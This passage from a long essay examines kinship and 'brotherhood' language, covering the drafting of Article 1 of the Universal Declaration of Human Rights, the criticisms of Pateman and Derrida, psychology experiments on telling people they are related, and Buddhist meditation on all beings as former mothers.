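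American soldiers fighting in the Philippines were less accepting of this kinship. In one of their songs, they said that the Filipino might be Taft's brother but was no friend of theirs. This looks like dilution, since the governor could call Filipinos brothers without making the soldiers feel any kinship with them.

The simplest reply is that younger brothers grow up. A man of forty doesn't need his elder brother's permission to run his own household, so calling him a "younger brother" justifies permanent authority only if he is permanently a child. Colonial rulers were really claiming the role of parents. But a guardian's authority has to serve the child and end at some point, whereas colonial powers usually judged for themselves whether they were serving their subjects and when to leave. They also spoke of wards, subject races and trusteeship, so they didn't need the word "brother" to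 make their case.

This suggests kinship language is safer when equal rights are already in place. Someone treated as a younger brother can ignore advice he doesn't like if he has a vote. P. C. Chang, a Chinese philosopher and diplomat, took up the same issue at the United Nations in the 1940s. According to Roth's *P.C. Chang and Charles Malik* (2023), he criticised European states and Japan for treating colonies as too immature for human rights to apply there in full.

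### How the drafters changed "All men are brothers"

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the United Nations' 1948 statement of the rights that belong to everyone. A commission chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt prepared it over almost two years. In 1947 the French jurist René Cassin wrote an early version of Article 1, which appears in the United Nations' *Revised Suggestions Submitted by the Representative of France*. The table shows what happened to that version's family words.

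| Version | How it opens | Family wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cassin's revised draft, 1947 | "All men are brothers" | "members of one family" |
| Commission's draft, December 1947 | "All men are born free and equal" | "should act towards one another like brothers" |
| Commission's vote, 1948 | "All people, men and women" | "in a spirit of brotherhood" |
| Final text, December 1948 | "All human beings are born free and equal" | "in a spirit of brotherhood" |

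Cassin presented brotherhood as a fact and put it before rights. He wrote that men, "being endowed with reason, members of one family", are free and have equal dignity and rights. A reader could easily take this to mean that men have rights partly because they are family. In the final text, rights come first and depend only on being born human, and brotherhood follows as a way people ought to behave. The drafters had moved from kinship by descent to something much closer to kinship by role.

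The main change came in December 1947, when the chair of a working group asked the delegates of France and the Philippines to write a sentence together (Morsink, *Article by Article*, 2022). They proposed that people should act "like brothers". The Philippines, whose people Taft had called "little brown brothers", had become independent of the United States seventeen months earlier.

### Hansa Mehta's objection

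On 12 December 1947 the full commission discussed this draft. Hansa Mehta, the Indian delegate, said she disliked both "all men" and "like brothers" because they were out of date and people might take them to exclude women. Roosevelt answered that "men" in this sense generally included all human beings. The commission approved the article by 12 votes to none, with five abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of 34th meeting* (1947).

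Mehta asked again for "human beings" or "persons". Fernand Dehousse of Belgium objected that if the delegates used "human beings", it would be logical to write "brothers and sisters" as well. He was arguing for a footnote instead, but his objection supports her point, since he evidently heard "brothers" as a word for men. The delegates settled for a note explaining that "men" meant everybody.

In 1948 Bodil Begtrup of Denmark, who chaired the UN's Commission on the Status of Women, and her allies pressed for further changes. The Commission on Human Rights replaced "like brothers" with "in a spirit of brotherhood". It also voted for an opening proposed by India and Britain, "All people, men and women", over Belgium's "All human beings". But Morsink reports that someone passed on the Belgian wording by mistake and the higher committees never noticed. Mehta often gets the credit for "all human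 beings", fairly, because she had asked for it first.

According to Columbia University's *Article 1*, delegates also considered mentioning sisters, but decided they didn't need to after the Australian delegate pointed out that the UN Charter used "mankind" without adding "womankind". This argument is weak because it defends one masculine word by pointing to another. Women abolitionists had done better more than a century earlier, when they adapted the seal to show a kneeling woman asking "Am I not a woman and a sister?"

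### Chang and the question of human origins

Cassin's early draft mentioned only reason. Chang suggested adding an idea whose literal translation from Chinese was "two-man-mindedness", and offered "sympathy" as one English equivalent. He meant *ren*, the humaneness that Mencius wanted King Xuan to extend to his people. The drafters added "conscience", which keeps rather little of his meaning because, unlike *ren*, it doesn't require another person.

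Chang had more success in keeping theories of human nature out of the article. In the autumn of 1948 Brazil wanted it to state that God had created human beings in his image. Other delegates thought that the existing phrase "endowed by nature" sounded like materialism. Chang supported deleting "by nature", hoping that Brazil would then withdraw its amendment and the delegates could avoid a vote on God. The phrase was deleted and Brazil withdrew the amendment. According to the United Nations' *Ninety-Ninth Meeting* (1948), the French delegate Salomon Grumbach also opposed any statement about man's origin that some delegates could not accept. He cited the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who thought nations should try to agree on what rights people have but not on where those rights come from.

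The delegates had reached the position that Douglass took at the end of his speech, though for a different reason. Douglass thought ancestry irrelevant to rights, while they mostly wanted a text that everybody could sign. They kept the word "born", but it no longer had anything to do with who a person's ancestors were. The Syrian delegate wanted it there to rule out the idea that a child could inherit the status of a slave.

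### Why "brotherhood" survived

Nobody seems to have made a full case for keeping the word "brotherhood", but there are several likely reasons. Cassin and others valued the link with the French Revolution's liberty, equality and fraternity. Begtrup's group had removed "brothers", and the abstract "brotherhood" may have seemed harmless. Even the Indian delegate in the 1948 debate, Lakshmi Menon, spoke of a general agreement that all men should live in freedom and brotherhood. And once the delegates had dropped the references to God and nature, the word committed them to very little. A Christian could associate it with God as the father of everyone, a French socialist with 1789, and Chang with *ren*.

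In October 1948 South Africa's delegate, whose government had just begun to build apartheid, questioned the reference to "dignity" in Article 1. According to the United Nations' *Ninety-Sixth Meeting* (1948), he argued that dignity was a broader concept than a right and didn't belong among the articles. He didn't object to brotherhood in that speech. He may simply have had nothing to say about it, but a government planning racial segregation could probably accept a phrase as flexible as "spirit of brotherhood" more easily than equal dignity.

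The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with South Africa, Saudi Arabia and six communist states abstaining. Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile, one of the drafters, remembered an atmosphere of real "solidarity and brotherhood among men and women" in the hall. The United Nations quotes his recollection in its history of the Declaration. He mentioned women explicitly, which the Declaration's phrase "spirit of brotherhood" does not.

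### Brotherhood as a duty beside the rights

Most of the Declaration's thirty articles give people claims, chiefly against governments, but the second sentence of Article 1 is about how people should treat one another. Suppose a refugee family arrives in a town. Officials give them asylum, schooling and medical care, but no neighbour will speak to them or tell them which bus goes to the hospital. Nobody has violated the family's rights, yet the neighbours aren't acting in a spirit of brotherhood.

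Chang told the other delegates that the first sentence of Article 1 stated rights, the second implied duties, and the two made a happy balance. If brotherhood did not come first, he said, the rights that followed would look more selfish. He and others therefore opposed moving the article into the preamble, where it would get less attention. Norway's delegate added that in international law the articles of a text carry more weight than its preamble. The proposal failed by 26 votes to 6, with ten abstentions, according to Columbia University.

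Article 1 imposes only a light duty. The drafters wrote "should", and no court can punish a person for failing to act in a spirit of brotherhood. Earlier proposals went further. Cassin's draft had an alternative article under which everyone owed society "obligations and sacrifices demanded for the common good". Cuba wanted to follow "like brothers" with a statement that respect for everyone's rights requires each person to do his duty. Apart from Article 1, the final text deals with duties mainly in Article 29, which mentions duties to the community without listing any. A reader can agree with all of Article 1 without giving anything up, unlike the people who gave to Paul's collection.

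But a heavier duty would have been dangerous if rights had depended on it, because governments often say that bad citizens have forfeited their rights. Under the final wording, a person who shows no brotherhood to others keeps all the rights he was born with, including the right not to be tortured and the right to a fair trial. The two sentences also cover slightly different people. A newborn baby can't act from reason and conscience, so the second sentence applies to her only as someone to whom others owe brotherhood. Her rights come from the first sentence, and she has them before she can treat others in the same spirit.

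### Pateman and Derrida on fraternity

The political theorist Carole Pateman would not have accepted Roosevelt's reply to Mehta. In *The Sexual Contract* (1988), she argues that fraternity means what it appears to mean, a bond between men. She is criticizing the theory that political authority comes from a contract among free individuals. Earlier defenders of monarchy had compared kings to fathers, and contract theorists replied that grown sons are free and equal. On Pateman's reading, the sons overthrew the father's political power but kept his power over women and shared it among themselves. Women entered the new order as wives, under an authority that the theorists treated as private. So when men declared themselves equal as brothers, they had already assumed that their wives would obey them. French history fits her argument, since Frenchwomen did not gain the right to vote until 1944.

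The French philosopher Jacques Derrida raised a related worry in *Politics of Friendship* (1994). He noticed that Western philosophers from Aristotle onwards kept describing the ideal friend as a kind of brother, and rarely took friendships between women, or between a woman and a man, seriously. Democrats then used the same image for equal citizens. In one of his examples, a speech in Plato, citizens are equal because one mother earth bore them all, much like the civic brothers of the *Republic*. Derrida thought this ties equality to birth, and therefore to a people or nation that has outsiders. Claims of universal fraternity don't necessarily escape the problem, because the people who make them tend to treat one nation as the model for everyone else, as Victor Hugo did when he gave France a special mission to humanity. Derrida also held that brotherhood is never simply a fact, because even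 people who appeal to blood are making some kind of pledge to each other and presenting it as natural.

Derrida wanted to know whether democracy could do without the image of fraternity. He wasn't asking people to stop caring about their brothers, and he didn't claim that every appeal to fraternity leads to violence. But if equality in Article 1 depends on brotherhood, both criticisms are serious.

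Pateman's is right about the word. Dehousse heard it as masculine, and the delegates talked themselves out of adding sisters. There are other traces of a male citizen in the Declaration, such as the worker in Article 23 who earns enough for "himself and his family". On the substance she has a weaker case. Article 2 forbids distinctions of sex in all the rights, and Article 16 gives men and women equal rights in marriage and divorce. The authority of husbands is exactly what, in her account, a contract between brothers leaves alone. A government that followed the Declaration would have to abolish it, whatever noun stands at the end of Article 1. (Many governments didn't follow it, of course, but they were not relying on the word "brotherhood".)

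Derrida's worry about birth applies better to Cassin's first draft than to the final text. "All men are brothers" presents a moral commitment as a fact of nature, just as Derrida describes, whereas "should act" makes clear that it is a commitment. The final wording includes every human being, since "one another" refers back to all human beings, but it leaves out animals. Charles Malik, the Lebanese philosopher who helped to write the Declaration, wanted to keep "reason and conscience" in Article 1 because they distinguish people from animals.

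He is more convincing about one nation setting itself up as the model. Cassin told the General Assembly that the Declaration, like the French one of 1789, was founded on liberty, equality and fraternity. According to Roth, Chang grew tired of hearing about French traditions, while Cassin complained that Chang was always citing Chinese philosophy. With both men in the room, along with Mehta and Malik, neither France nor China could easily present its own version of brotherhood as everyone's. Colonial powers had more chance to do so afterwards, when they argued about how far human rights treaties should apply in their territories. Chang's complaint about maturity is more useful for understanding that problem than the wording of Article 1.

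Nobody would lose a right if the last clause of Article 1 were deleted, because none of the rights depends on it. This weakens both criticisms, since the phrase can do much less harm than fraternity did in the societies Pateman and Derrida had in mind. Any good it does must also come from how people respond to it, and nobody appears to have measured that.

### The case for keeping the word

The duty is worth keeping, because people need things from one another that they can't claim from a state. "Friendship" would be a poor name for it, since people choose their friends and can drop them. "Solidarity" often refers to people with a common interest, such as strikers. Siblings don't choose each other, can disagree badly without ceasing to be siblings, and as adults have no authority over each other. These features suit a relationship among several billion people who mostly haven't met. Oppressed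 people have also used the language of brotherhood themselves. Unlike the kneeling man pictured with the antislavery motto, Douglass used it to accuse his country of betraying its own beliefs.

The appeal to kinship does not require the masculine form. The 1948 Chinese text used an idiom for siblings that names neither sex, saying people should be as close as hands and feet. In 2019, Pope Francis and Ahmad al-Tayyeb called human beings "brothers and sisters" without weakening the phrase. Anyone drafting Article 1 today should follow Mehta's example and use wording that includes women. Changing the existing text is riskier, because governments that met to replace one noun could also propose amendments to the article on equality in marriage.

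## Experiments that tell people they are related

Winners of Pakistan's lottery experienced a whole pilgrimage, so nobody can tell how much of its effect came from the talk of brotherhood. In an experiment, researchers can test kinship language alone by giving some people a message about kinship and others a different message or none, then comparing the two groups. In most of these experiments, researchers use kinship by descent, telling people that an enemy shares their genes or that everyone alive is a cousin.

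### Jews and Arabs as "genetic brothers"

*Living in a Genetic World* (Kimel et al., 2016) reports four experiments on how Jews and Arabs see each other. In the first, 123 Jewish and 57 Arab students in Michigan read what looked like a BBC news story. Some read that Jews and Arabs are "genetic brothers" with strikingly similar DNA, and others read that they are not. Geneticists have published evidence for both views. The students believed the study was about memory and distraction, and the questions about Jews and Arabs were supposedly among the distractions.

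Each student rated typical Jewish and Arab Americans on four eight-point scales, such as peaceful to violent. Those who had read that the two groups were genetic brothers rated the other group 0.95 points worse than their own, compared with 1.39 points among those who had read the opposite. The story didn't affect results on a timed test of automatic associations, or ratings of African Americans, whom it didn't mention. Any extra goodwill went only to the people described as brothers. This is a boundary shift, but a fairly harmless one, since ratings of African Americans didn't fall.

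In the second experiment, Jewish students played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent with the surname Mohammed. Before each round, the student chose the volume of the noise the opponent would hear after losing. Level 0 was silence, level 1 was 60 decibels and level 10 was 105, about as loud as a fire alarm. Kimel and colleagues analysed only the first of nine rounds, because players soon start copying their opponent. They kept results from 113 of the 131 students. Those who had read about genetic brothers chose level 3.61 on average and the others 4.50, a difference of about 4 decibels. The groups didn't differ in how long they made the noise last.

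This result is valuable because it shows how people treated someone they believed was real, whereas most studies of kinship messages collect opinions. But the students gave up nothing by choosing a quieter blast, and even the gentler group chose to blast a stranger who had done nothing to them.

Neither experiment had a neutral story, so the story about genetic brothers may have made students kinder, or the other story may have made them harsher. Kimel and colleagues added a neutral story to the last two experiments. The table shows how strongly people agreed afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7, that Jews and Arabs are genetically similar.

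| Participants | "Genetic brothers" | Neutral story | "Not genetic brothers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish and Arab students in Michigan | 5.17 | – | 3.17 |
| Jewish students in Michigan | 4.95 | – | 4.08 |
| American Jews online | 5.96 | 5.41 | 3.32 |
| Jewish Israelis on trains | 4.67 | 4.85 | 3.55 |

People who read the neutral story already tended to think the two groups were similar. The story about genetic brothers therefore added little to what readers believed, while the opposite story contradicted it.

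The third experiment included 189 American Jews, after exclusions. Their dislike of Arabs, measured as before, was 0.37 after the brothers story, 0.63 after the neutral one and 0.94 after the story denying kinship. Only the highest and lowest figures differed by more than chance could easily explain. Support for Israel pursuing peaceful diplomacy with the Palestinians was 6.72 out of 10 after the brothers story and about 6.1 after either of the others. This difference is the only sign in the four experiments that hearing about kinship is better than hearing nothing about it, and the evidence is thin, because a difference that large would turn up about once in 18 attempts if the story had no effect.

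In the fourth experiment, Kimel and colleagues approached 184 Jewish Israelis on commuter trains and gave them chocolates for taking part. Many were listening to music or talking on the phone, and only 93 passed the checks on whether they had read the story. The brothers story did not make people believe in genetic similarity any more than the neutral story did, so the researchers combined those two groups and compared them with the people who had read that Jews and Arabs are not genetic brothers. On six-point scales, the people who read the "not brothers" story were 0.88 points less willing to accept compromises such as stopping settlement building, 0.96 points more willing to exclude Palestinian citizens of Israel from politics, and 0.81 points more willing to harm Palestinians collectively for military ends.

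These are large differences for one news story, but they come from half the original sample, and the researchers merged two of their three groups after seeing that the brothers story hadn't changed people's beliefs. Still, the four experiments together suggest that denying kinship may do more harm than asserting it does good. George Fitzhugh, the defender of slavery who feared that the theory of separate origins would make masters crueller, might have expected this. If so, kinship language may be most useful for answering people who say that some group is a different kind of being. A peacemaker couldn't extend the phrase "genetic brothers" to everyone, though, because people count as closely related only in comparison with others who are less related.

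In Israel, appeals to a shared religious heritage may improve attitudes between groups more than appeals to shared genes. In *Abrahamic Family or Start-Up Nation?* (2025), Goldberg and Abo Elhija Sliman studied 324 Muslim seventh-grade pupils. Those who had a 45-minute lesson on the parallels between Muslim and Jewish religious duties felt less threatened by Jews and more willing to mix with them than those who had an ordinary history lesson. However, an earlier study of such lessons found no effect on Muslim pupils, or the opposite effect. The lesson covered religious similarities, so the study is only weak evidence about the effects of claiming common ancestry.

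### A talk about the human family tree

Reinhardt and Whitehouse (2024), in *Why care for humanity?*, tested a claim of kinship that covers everyone. They showed Americans a talk by the journalist A. J. Jacobs, who demonstrates that he is a distant cousin of various celebrities, describes a single family tree for all of humanity, and hopes that people will be kinder once they know they are related. Of the 319 people in the final sample, some answered questions after watching the talk and the others answered before watching it.

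The main measure was identity fusion, a felt oneness with a group. People chose one of five pictures of two circles, one for themselves and one for the group, with overlap scored from 1 (least) to 5 (most). The talk raised fusion with humanity by 0.34 points, with Americans by 0.39 and with the extended family by 0.34. Fusion with the immediate family rose by 0.09, which could easily be chance.

Aristotle would have expected family feeling to weaken as the family grew, but it didn't. This is better evidence against dilution than the surveys of moral concern, where nearly everyone gave their family the highest rating. Oddly, though, a talk about the whole world raised fusion with Americans slightly more than fusion with humanity. Perhaps people thought of other Americans as the cousins they were most likely to meet, or perhaps a funny, friendly talk makes people feel closer to almost anybody.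 Reinhardt and Whitehouse acknowledge that the humour, the celebrities and Jacobs's direct plea for friendliness could all have contributed.

The talk had no detectable effect on how participants divided an imaginary $100 between a random American and a random person from anywhere in the world. Without the talk, they gave the American $51 and the other person $49, so there was almost no favouritism to remove. With the talk, the split changed by 80 cents, well within chance. People are probably less even-handed with their own money, though earlier research found that imaginary splits like this predict real ones.

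Reinhardt and Whitehouse think that greater fusion with humanity and greater fusion with Americans may have cancelled out, and their figures make it possible to check. Among people equally fused with Americans, each extra point of fusion with humanity went with about $4.07 more for the person from anywhere. Each extra point of fusion with Americans went with about $4.07 more for the American. Multiplying by the effects of the talk gives

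towards the person from anywhere: 0.335 × $4.07 = $1.36

towards the American: 0.393 × $4.07 = $1.60

The two effects nearly cancel. But even if fusion with Americans had stayed the same, the talk would have moved only $1.36 out of $100. As in some studies of family and strangers, participants also couldn't keep any of the money, so someone who came to care more about both people had no way to show it.

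The talk's message was about all humanity, but its effect was clearer between political parties, where people did have favourites. When participants divided $100 between a Democrat and a Republican, those who had watched the talk came $6.05 closer to an equal split. Democrats felt 0.70 points closer to Republicans, and Republicans felt 0.77 points closer to Democrats, though the sample had only about 50 Republicans. Neither group felt significantly less close to its own party.

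In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how humanity could unite to address global challenges*, Whitehouse says the research shows that "we can create powerful bonds uniting all of humanity". The effect was a third of a point on a five-point scale, measured in one country minutes after a talk, which is far too little to support that claim.

Du, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Information regarding shared genes between humans improves attitudes towards world members*, used genetics instead of a family tree. They report that ordinary people think different races share 68 percent of their genes. Their eleven-minute video explains that all humans share 99.9 percent of their genes. The comparison group watched a video about music and a child's brain. They tested 123 New Zealanders of European descent, then 93 and 150 people in Britain. In all three studies, attitudes towards people in other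 countries improved more among those who saw the genetics video. In the last study, the improvement didn't depend on age or political views.

Getting the same result three times is some evidence that the video has an effect, but the shared 99.9 percent is no evidence of kinship. Viewers may have learned that races differ much less than they thought, and come to see race as less important, without feeling that anyone was family. PsyPost's report on the study suggests measuring belief in fixed racial essences to test whether the video works this way. One question was how much people believed "in being loyal to all mankind", and anyone who had just watched a lesson on human unity could guess the expected answer.

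### Four speeches about climate change

Reinhardt and Whitehouse think people can become fused with a group either by believing they share its ancestry or by having been through the same life-changing experiences. *Why care for humanity?* includes a survey of 933 American women that is relevant to shared experience. Mothers felt slightly closer to the world's mothers than to the world's women (3.42 against 3.20), and offered the mothers about $8 more out of an imaginary $100. Women without children also offered mothers about $3 more, so some of this generosity doesn't depend on sharing the experience.

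The two researchers then put both ideas into speeches. For *What kinds of speeches motivate climate action?* (2025), Reinhardt and Whitehouse recorded Ralph Regenvanu, the climate minister of the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, giving four short speeches that differed only in the middle paragraph:

- The science speech said that greenhouse gases are heating the planet and making extreme weather more frequent.
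- The morality speech said that rich countries caused most of the problem and poor ones suffer most from it.
- The shared-experience speech said that people on the other side of the world have lived through very similar events, such as a birth or a death.
- The ancestry speech said that everyone descends from a common ancestor and belongs to "one great human family".

The final sample was 2,705 people in the United States, Britain and South Africa. Each person watched one speech before answering, except for a control group that answered first. This is a fairer test than the one with Jacobs's talk, because it compares a kinship message with other messages as well as with no message. All four speeches raised fusion with humanity, even the one about greenhouse gases. Some of the rise after Jacobs's talk may therefore have come from hearing anyone address the whole world, rather than from the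 idea of a family tree. But the ancestry speech raised fusion more than each of the other three, so the claim of kinship seems to have had an additional effect.

Participants decided how much of a possible £10 prize to give to a climate charity, and 25 of them, drawn at random, won the prize, which was divided as they had chosen. All four speeches raised donations by about the same amount, although Reinhardt and Whitehouse had predicted that the ancestry and shared-experience speeches would do better.

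The link between fusion and giving was probably too weak for the prediction to come true. In the control group, people at the bottom of the fusion scale donated £2.08 on average and people at the top £3.44, a difference of £1.36 over four points, or 34p a point. In Britain, the ancestry speech raised fusion by 0.21 to 0.26 points more than the other speeches did, so it should have brought in only 7p to 9p more per person, which would be very hard to detect.

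The donations are better evidence than an imaginary split because people could keep the money. But with 25 winners among roughly 3,000 participants, promising to donate a pound cost the average person less than a penny. People who make that promise might still not give up a holiday or vote for a carbon tax.

The ancestry and shared-experience speeches did leave people feeling less sad, angry and helpless than the speeches about science and morality. It's unclear whether this is an advantage, because despair can stop people from acting, but anger at an injustice helps motivate them.

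### Who claims the kinship

Two months earlier, Whitehouse had recorded the same four speeches himself and shown them to 928 people in Britain. The table compares his results with Regenvanu's British results. Each figure is the change from the control group.

| Speech | Fusion: Regenvanu | Fusion: Whitehouse | Donation: Regenvanu | Donation: Whitehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | +0.30 | +0.11 | +£0.71 | +£0.28 |
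| Morality | +0.29 | +0.22 | +£0.57 | +£0.52 |
| Shared experience | +0.25 | +0.24 | +£0.75 | +£0.59 |
| Ancestry | +0.51 | +0.10 | +£0.62 | +£0.15 |

The claim that everyone is family was the most effective way to raise fusion with humanity when Regenvanu made it, but it had no clear effect on anything when Whitehouse did. This difference in fusion is the only difference between the speakers that is unlikely to be chance. The comparison was unplanned, and the two men differ in nationality, profession and much else, so it would be rash to rely on it heavily.

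Reinhardt and Whitehouse suggest that the idea of a global family feels less abstract to British people when it comes from someone in the global South. That seems plausible, because a minister from a threatened island who says that all humans are relatives is not making a general remark, as a British professor would be, but asking his listeners to treat him as family, as the man on the antislavery seal did.

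Changing a group's name can likewise change how people picture it without changing what they are willing to do. *Unpacking all-inclusive superordinate categories* (Carmona, Guerra and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 224 people from 36 countries. Some were prompted to think about "humans" and others about "citizens of the world". The word "humans" made the group seem more of a unit, with more of a shared essence, but it didn't make people more willing to help migrants.

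### How long the effects last and how sincere they are

People in experiments sometimes guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Psychologists call these demand effects. Kimel and colleagues guarded against them best, by hiding the study's purpose and never letting students know that they had been chosen for their ethnicity. People who have just heard Jacobs describe the human family, and are then asked to pick a picture of their closeness to humanity, can easily guess which answer he would like.

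Reinhardt and Whitehouse (2025) discuss this problem in *Appeals to shared suffering in the context of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*. They cite research in which telling participants the purpose of five online experiments on politics did not change the results. They also cite a study of Pakistanis with anti-American views, many of whom kept expressing those views in anonymous answers even when doing so cost them money. These findings are more reassuring about firm political opinions than about fusion with humanity, because few people have a settled view of how far their circle overlaps with humanity's, and they lose nothing by moving it.

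Demand effects are also a poor explanation for some of the results. If people had only wanted to please, Whitehouse's ancestry speech should have worked about as well as Regenvanu's, since the wanted answer was just as obvious. The story about genetic brothers should also have improved ratings on the automatic test if the students had come to like the other group more deeply, and it didn't. (That test is hard to shift by any means, so this counts only a little against the change being real.)

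Much less is known about how long the effects last. Reinhardt and Whitehouse measured fusion straight after Jacobs's talk and left its duration to future research. The closest evidence comes from their study of shared suffering, which used a three-minute speech about Israeli and Palestinian parents who had seen their children killed. The speaker made no claim about common ancestry. In December 2023, 159 Jewish and Muslim Americans rated both sides before and after watching the speech, on a 0-to-1 index of fusion, trust and openness to friendship.

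Among those who also answered three days later, the average rating of the less favoured side rose from 0.239 to 0.280, then fell to 0.261, so about half the gain remained. There was no control group, and these people were getting news from Gaza every day, so other things could have changed their answers. Their rating of their own side also fell over the three days, from 0.730 to 0.705. The gap between the two sides therefore narrowed partly because people came to think less well of their own, which most preachers of brotherhood do not intend. Reinhardt and Whitehouse suggest that the speech may have led people to reflect critically on their own side.

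The effects of even strong experiences may wear off. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* reports that the fusion produced by going through hardship together does not last forever. The pilgrims in the Hajj study still differed from the lottery's losers five to eight months later, but they had spent about 40 days away from home. The effect of a few sentences about a common ancestor would probably not last as long. A preacher can repeat the sentences every week, but nobody yet knows whether repetition would strengthen the effect or make people stop listening.

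### Brothers on one side of a conflict

Jacobs and Regenvanu called everyone family, but in wars and feuds people more often call their own side brothers, and this can make them more willing to support violence. Abou-Abdallah, Kashima and Harb (2016), in *“Brothers” in Arms*, asked people in Lebanon and Australia to judge a conflict they weren't part of. Participants said how far they approved of one group's members fighting another group to benefit fellow members. They approved more when the other group posed a threat, and this effect was stronger when the fighters addressed one another with words like "brothers". This held in both countries and among both women and men.

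This is one of the few experiments to vary the family word itself without also teaching participants about genetics. It shows that the word can affect bystanders, who had no reason to feel that the fighters were their own kin but could recognise what brothers owe each other. That supports the idea that a family word can create a sense of duty without warm feeling. Here the duty was to fight, so the word made an attack on outsiders look more acceptable. Approving of violence in a story is very different from taking part in it, but armies and militias need bystanders' approval.

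The feeling of shared biology can have a similar effect on members of a group. The review *Fusing concept to theory* describes research in which reminding people of biological traits they share with their group made the group feel more like family, and they then said they were more willing to fight or die for it. The message is close to the one in Jacobs's talk. The main difference is that humanity, unlike a nation, currently has no enemies.

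People may also identify less with humanity when they feel threatened. Albarello and Rubini (2022), in *At the roots of attribution of human rights to migrants*, studied 141 Italian students, some of whom read a text that presented migrants as a threat, either to the country's safety and prosperity or to its values. Students who read about either threat identified less with humanity than those who read nothing. Those who read about the threat to safety and prosperity were also less inclined to say that migrants have human rights. A politician who wants people to see migrants as family is therefore competing with others who describe them as a danger, and people may be least likely to feel that kinship when migrants need it.

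### How common humanity can excuse wrongdoing

A universal message can also do harm, particularly after one group has wronged another. Saying that both sides are human leaves out which side did the wrong. In a study of 58 people, Morton and Postmes (2011), in *Moral duty or moral defence?*, found that the more shared humanity members of the group responsible saw with the victims, the less guilt they felt and the more forgiveness they expected, though this was only a correlation. In a second study of 52 people, the effect appeared only when participants had reason to doubt their own group's morality, which suggests that they were using common humanity as a defence.

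What people think human beings are like also matters. In *What does it mean to be human?* (2011), Morton and Postmes asked 83 British people to consider the torture of Iraqi prisoners by British soldiers. Some thought of everyone involved as human beings and others thought of the two nations, with either a kind or a cruel view of human nature in mind. Those who thought of everyone as human, and of humans as cruel, felt less guilt and found the torture easier to justify. If humans are cruel by nature, the soldiers had done nothing unusual. The ancestry speech allows the same excuse, because people know from the story of Cain that brothers kill each other too.

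*Awareness of Common Humanity Reduces Empathy and Heightens Expectations of Forgiveness* (Greenaway, Louis and Wohl, 2012) reports two small experiments, with 41 and 74 people. Members of groups that had done wrong expected more forgiveness when they thought of the victims as fellow humans. In the second experiment, this effect depended on the wrong seeming long past.

The same appeal may make victims less willing to pursue their own cause. Greenaway, Quinn and Louis (2011), in *Appealing to common humanity increases forgiveness but reduces collective action*, studied 109 members of a group that had suffered historical atrocities. Those who heard an appeal to common humanity forgave the perpetrators more than those who focused on the two groups, but they were also less inclined to act together for their own group. Both effects seemed to come from identifying less with that group. So an appeal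 can reduce hostility but also make it easier to leave an injustice in place, and researchers who measured only forgiveness would miss the second effect.

That result may not hold for every group. Uluğ, Acar and colleagues (2026), including Greenaway, repeated the test with Alevis, a religious minority found mainly in Turkey, in *The effect of common humanity on forgiveness and collective action*. In three experiments, with 222, 164 and 183 people, the appeal changed neither forgiveness nor the intention to act. In the first, it also didn't make people think of themselves more as human beings. Alevis described their community as humanist and peaceful, so perhaps the appeal added nothing to how they already thought, much as the story about genetic brothers added little for Israelis on the train. But differences in how strongly people held those norms didn't explain the results in the third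 experiment, and the original finding, which rests on one experiment with 109 people, may have been a fluke.

These studies used the idea of common humanity without family words. Family words could make the problem worse, because many families press an injured member to forgive for the sake of peace. They could also make it better, because a brother who has cheated his sister owes her more of an explanation than a stranger would. Frederick Douglass used brotherhood in this second way, as an accusation. An appeal like his describes what one side of the family has done to the other, so it gives the victims a reason to keep protesting and the perpetrators no excuse to feel forgiven.

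## Kinship with all living beings in Buddhism and in arguments from evolution

The speakers in those experiments asked people to feel close to humanity. Buddhists have asked for much wider concern, including for ants and mosquitoes, and have often taught it by talking about mothers. Two early texts in Pali, the language of the oldest complete Buddhist scriptures, use mothers as examples in quite different ways.

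In the *Metta Sutta*, a short poem about goodwill (*metta*), the Buddha tells his followers to develop a boundless heart towards all beings, just as a mother would risk her life to protect her only child. The comparison is odd because few feelings are more partial than a mother's love for an only child. In one translation on Access to Insight, people should cherish all living beings as the mother cherishes her child. The American monk Thanissaro Bhikkhu calls this reading a misunderstanding in a note to his own translation, *Khp 9. Karaṇīya Mettā Sutta*. He thinks the child stands for a person's own goodwill, which they should protect as fiercely as the mother protects her child.

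The grammar gives his reading some support. In Reading Faithfully's *Sutta Nipāta 1.8*, which sets the Pali beside an English version, a person develops the heart, which opens towards all creatures. His reading is also more manageable in practice, because a person can try never to hate a mosquito but can't risk their life for every one.

The other text is a set of discourses on rebirth that includes Access to Insight's *Mata Sutta*. The Buddha says that rebirth has no discoverable beginning, so it is hard to find a being who has not at some time been one's mother. He says the same of fathers, brothers, sisters, sons and daughters. He concludes that people have suffered and buried their dead for so long that they should lose their taste for worldly existence and seek release from it. He does not conclude that they should love everyone, though later Buddhists used the same idea to teach love.

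### The Tibetan meditation on mothers

Tibetan Buddhists use former mothers in a meditation with seven steps, which Study Buddhism's *Seven-Part Cause and Effect Meditation for Bodhichitta* explains in detail. Before starting, the meditator tries to become equally open to friends, enemies and strangers, on the ground that over endless lives everyone has been all three. The steps are then:

1. Recognise that every being has been one's mother.
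2. Remember the kindness of one's mother in this life, beginning in the womb, and reflect that every other being was once as kind.
3. Wish to repay that kindness. The meditator imagines their mother blind and confused at the edge of a cliff, with her child beside her, knowing how to help.
4. Wish for everyone to have happiness and its causes.
5. Wish for everyone to be free of suffering and its causes.
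6. Resolve to take responsibility for helping them.
7. Aim to become a Buddha in order to do it well. This aim is called *bodhichitta*.

Warmth towards everyone should arise by itself after the third step. The fifth step includes caring about each being as a mother cares about her only child, so the meditator, who began as everyone's child, takes on a role more like a mother's.

Most of the feeling comes from the second step, where the meditator recalls what a real person did. The first step gives the reason to extend that feeling to others. Mencius also asked people to extend their care for their parents to others, but he did not require them to see strangers as family. The Tibetan version is closer to kinship by role than by descent, because the meditator owes a debt to the former mother for her care and need not be related to her by blood now.

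The reasoning behind the first step has a gap. Study Buddhism argues that because past lives have no beginning and the number of beings is limited, everyone must have been everyone's mother. But endless births among a limited number of beings prove only that at least one being has been a given person's mother endlessly often. Another might never have been. The argument also needs rebirth to mix beings thoroughly. Suppose there are a million possible mothers, each equally likely at every birth. The chance that a particular one has never been a person's mother after *n* births is

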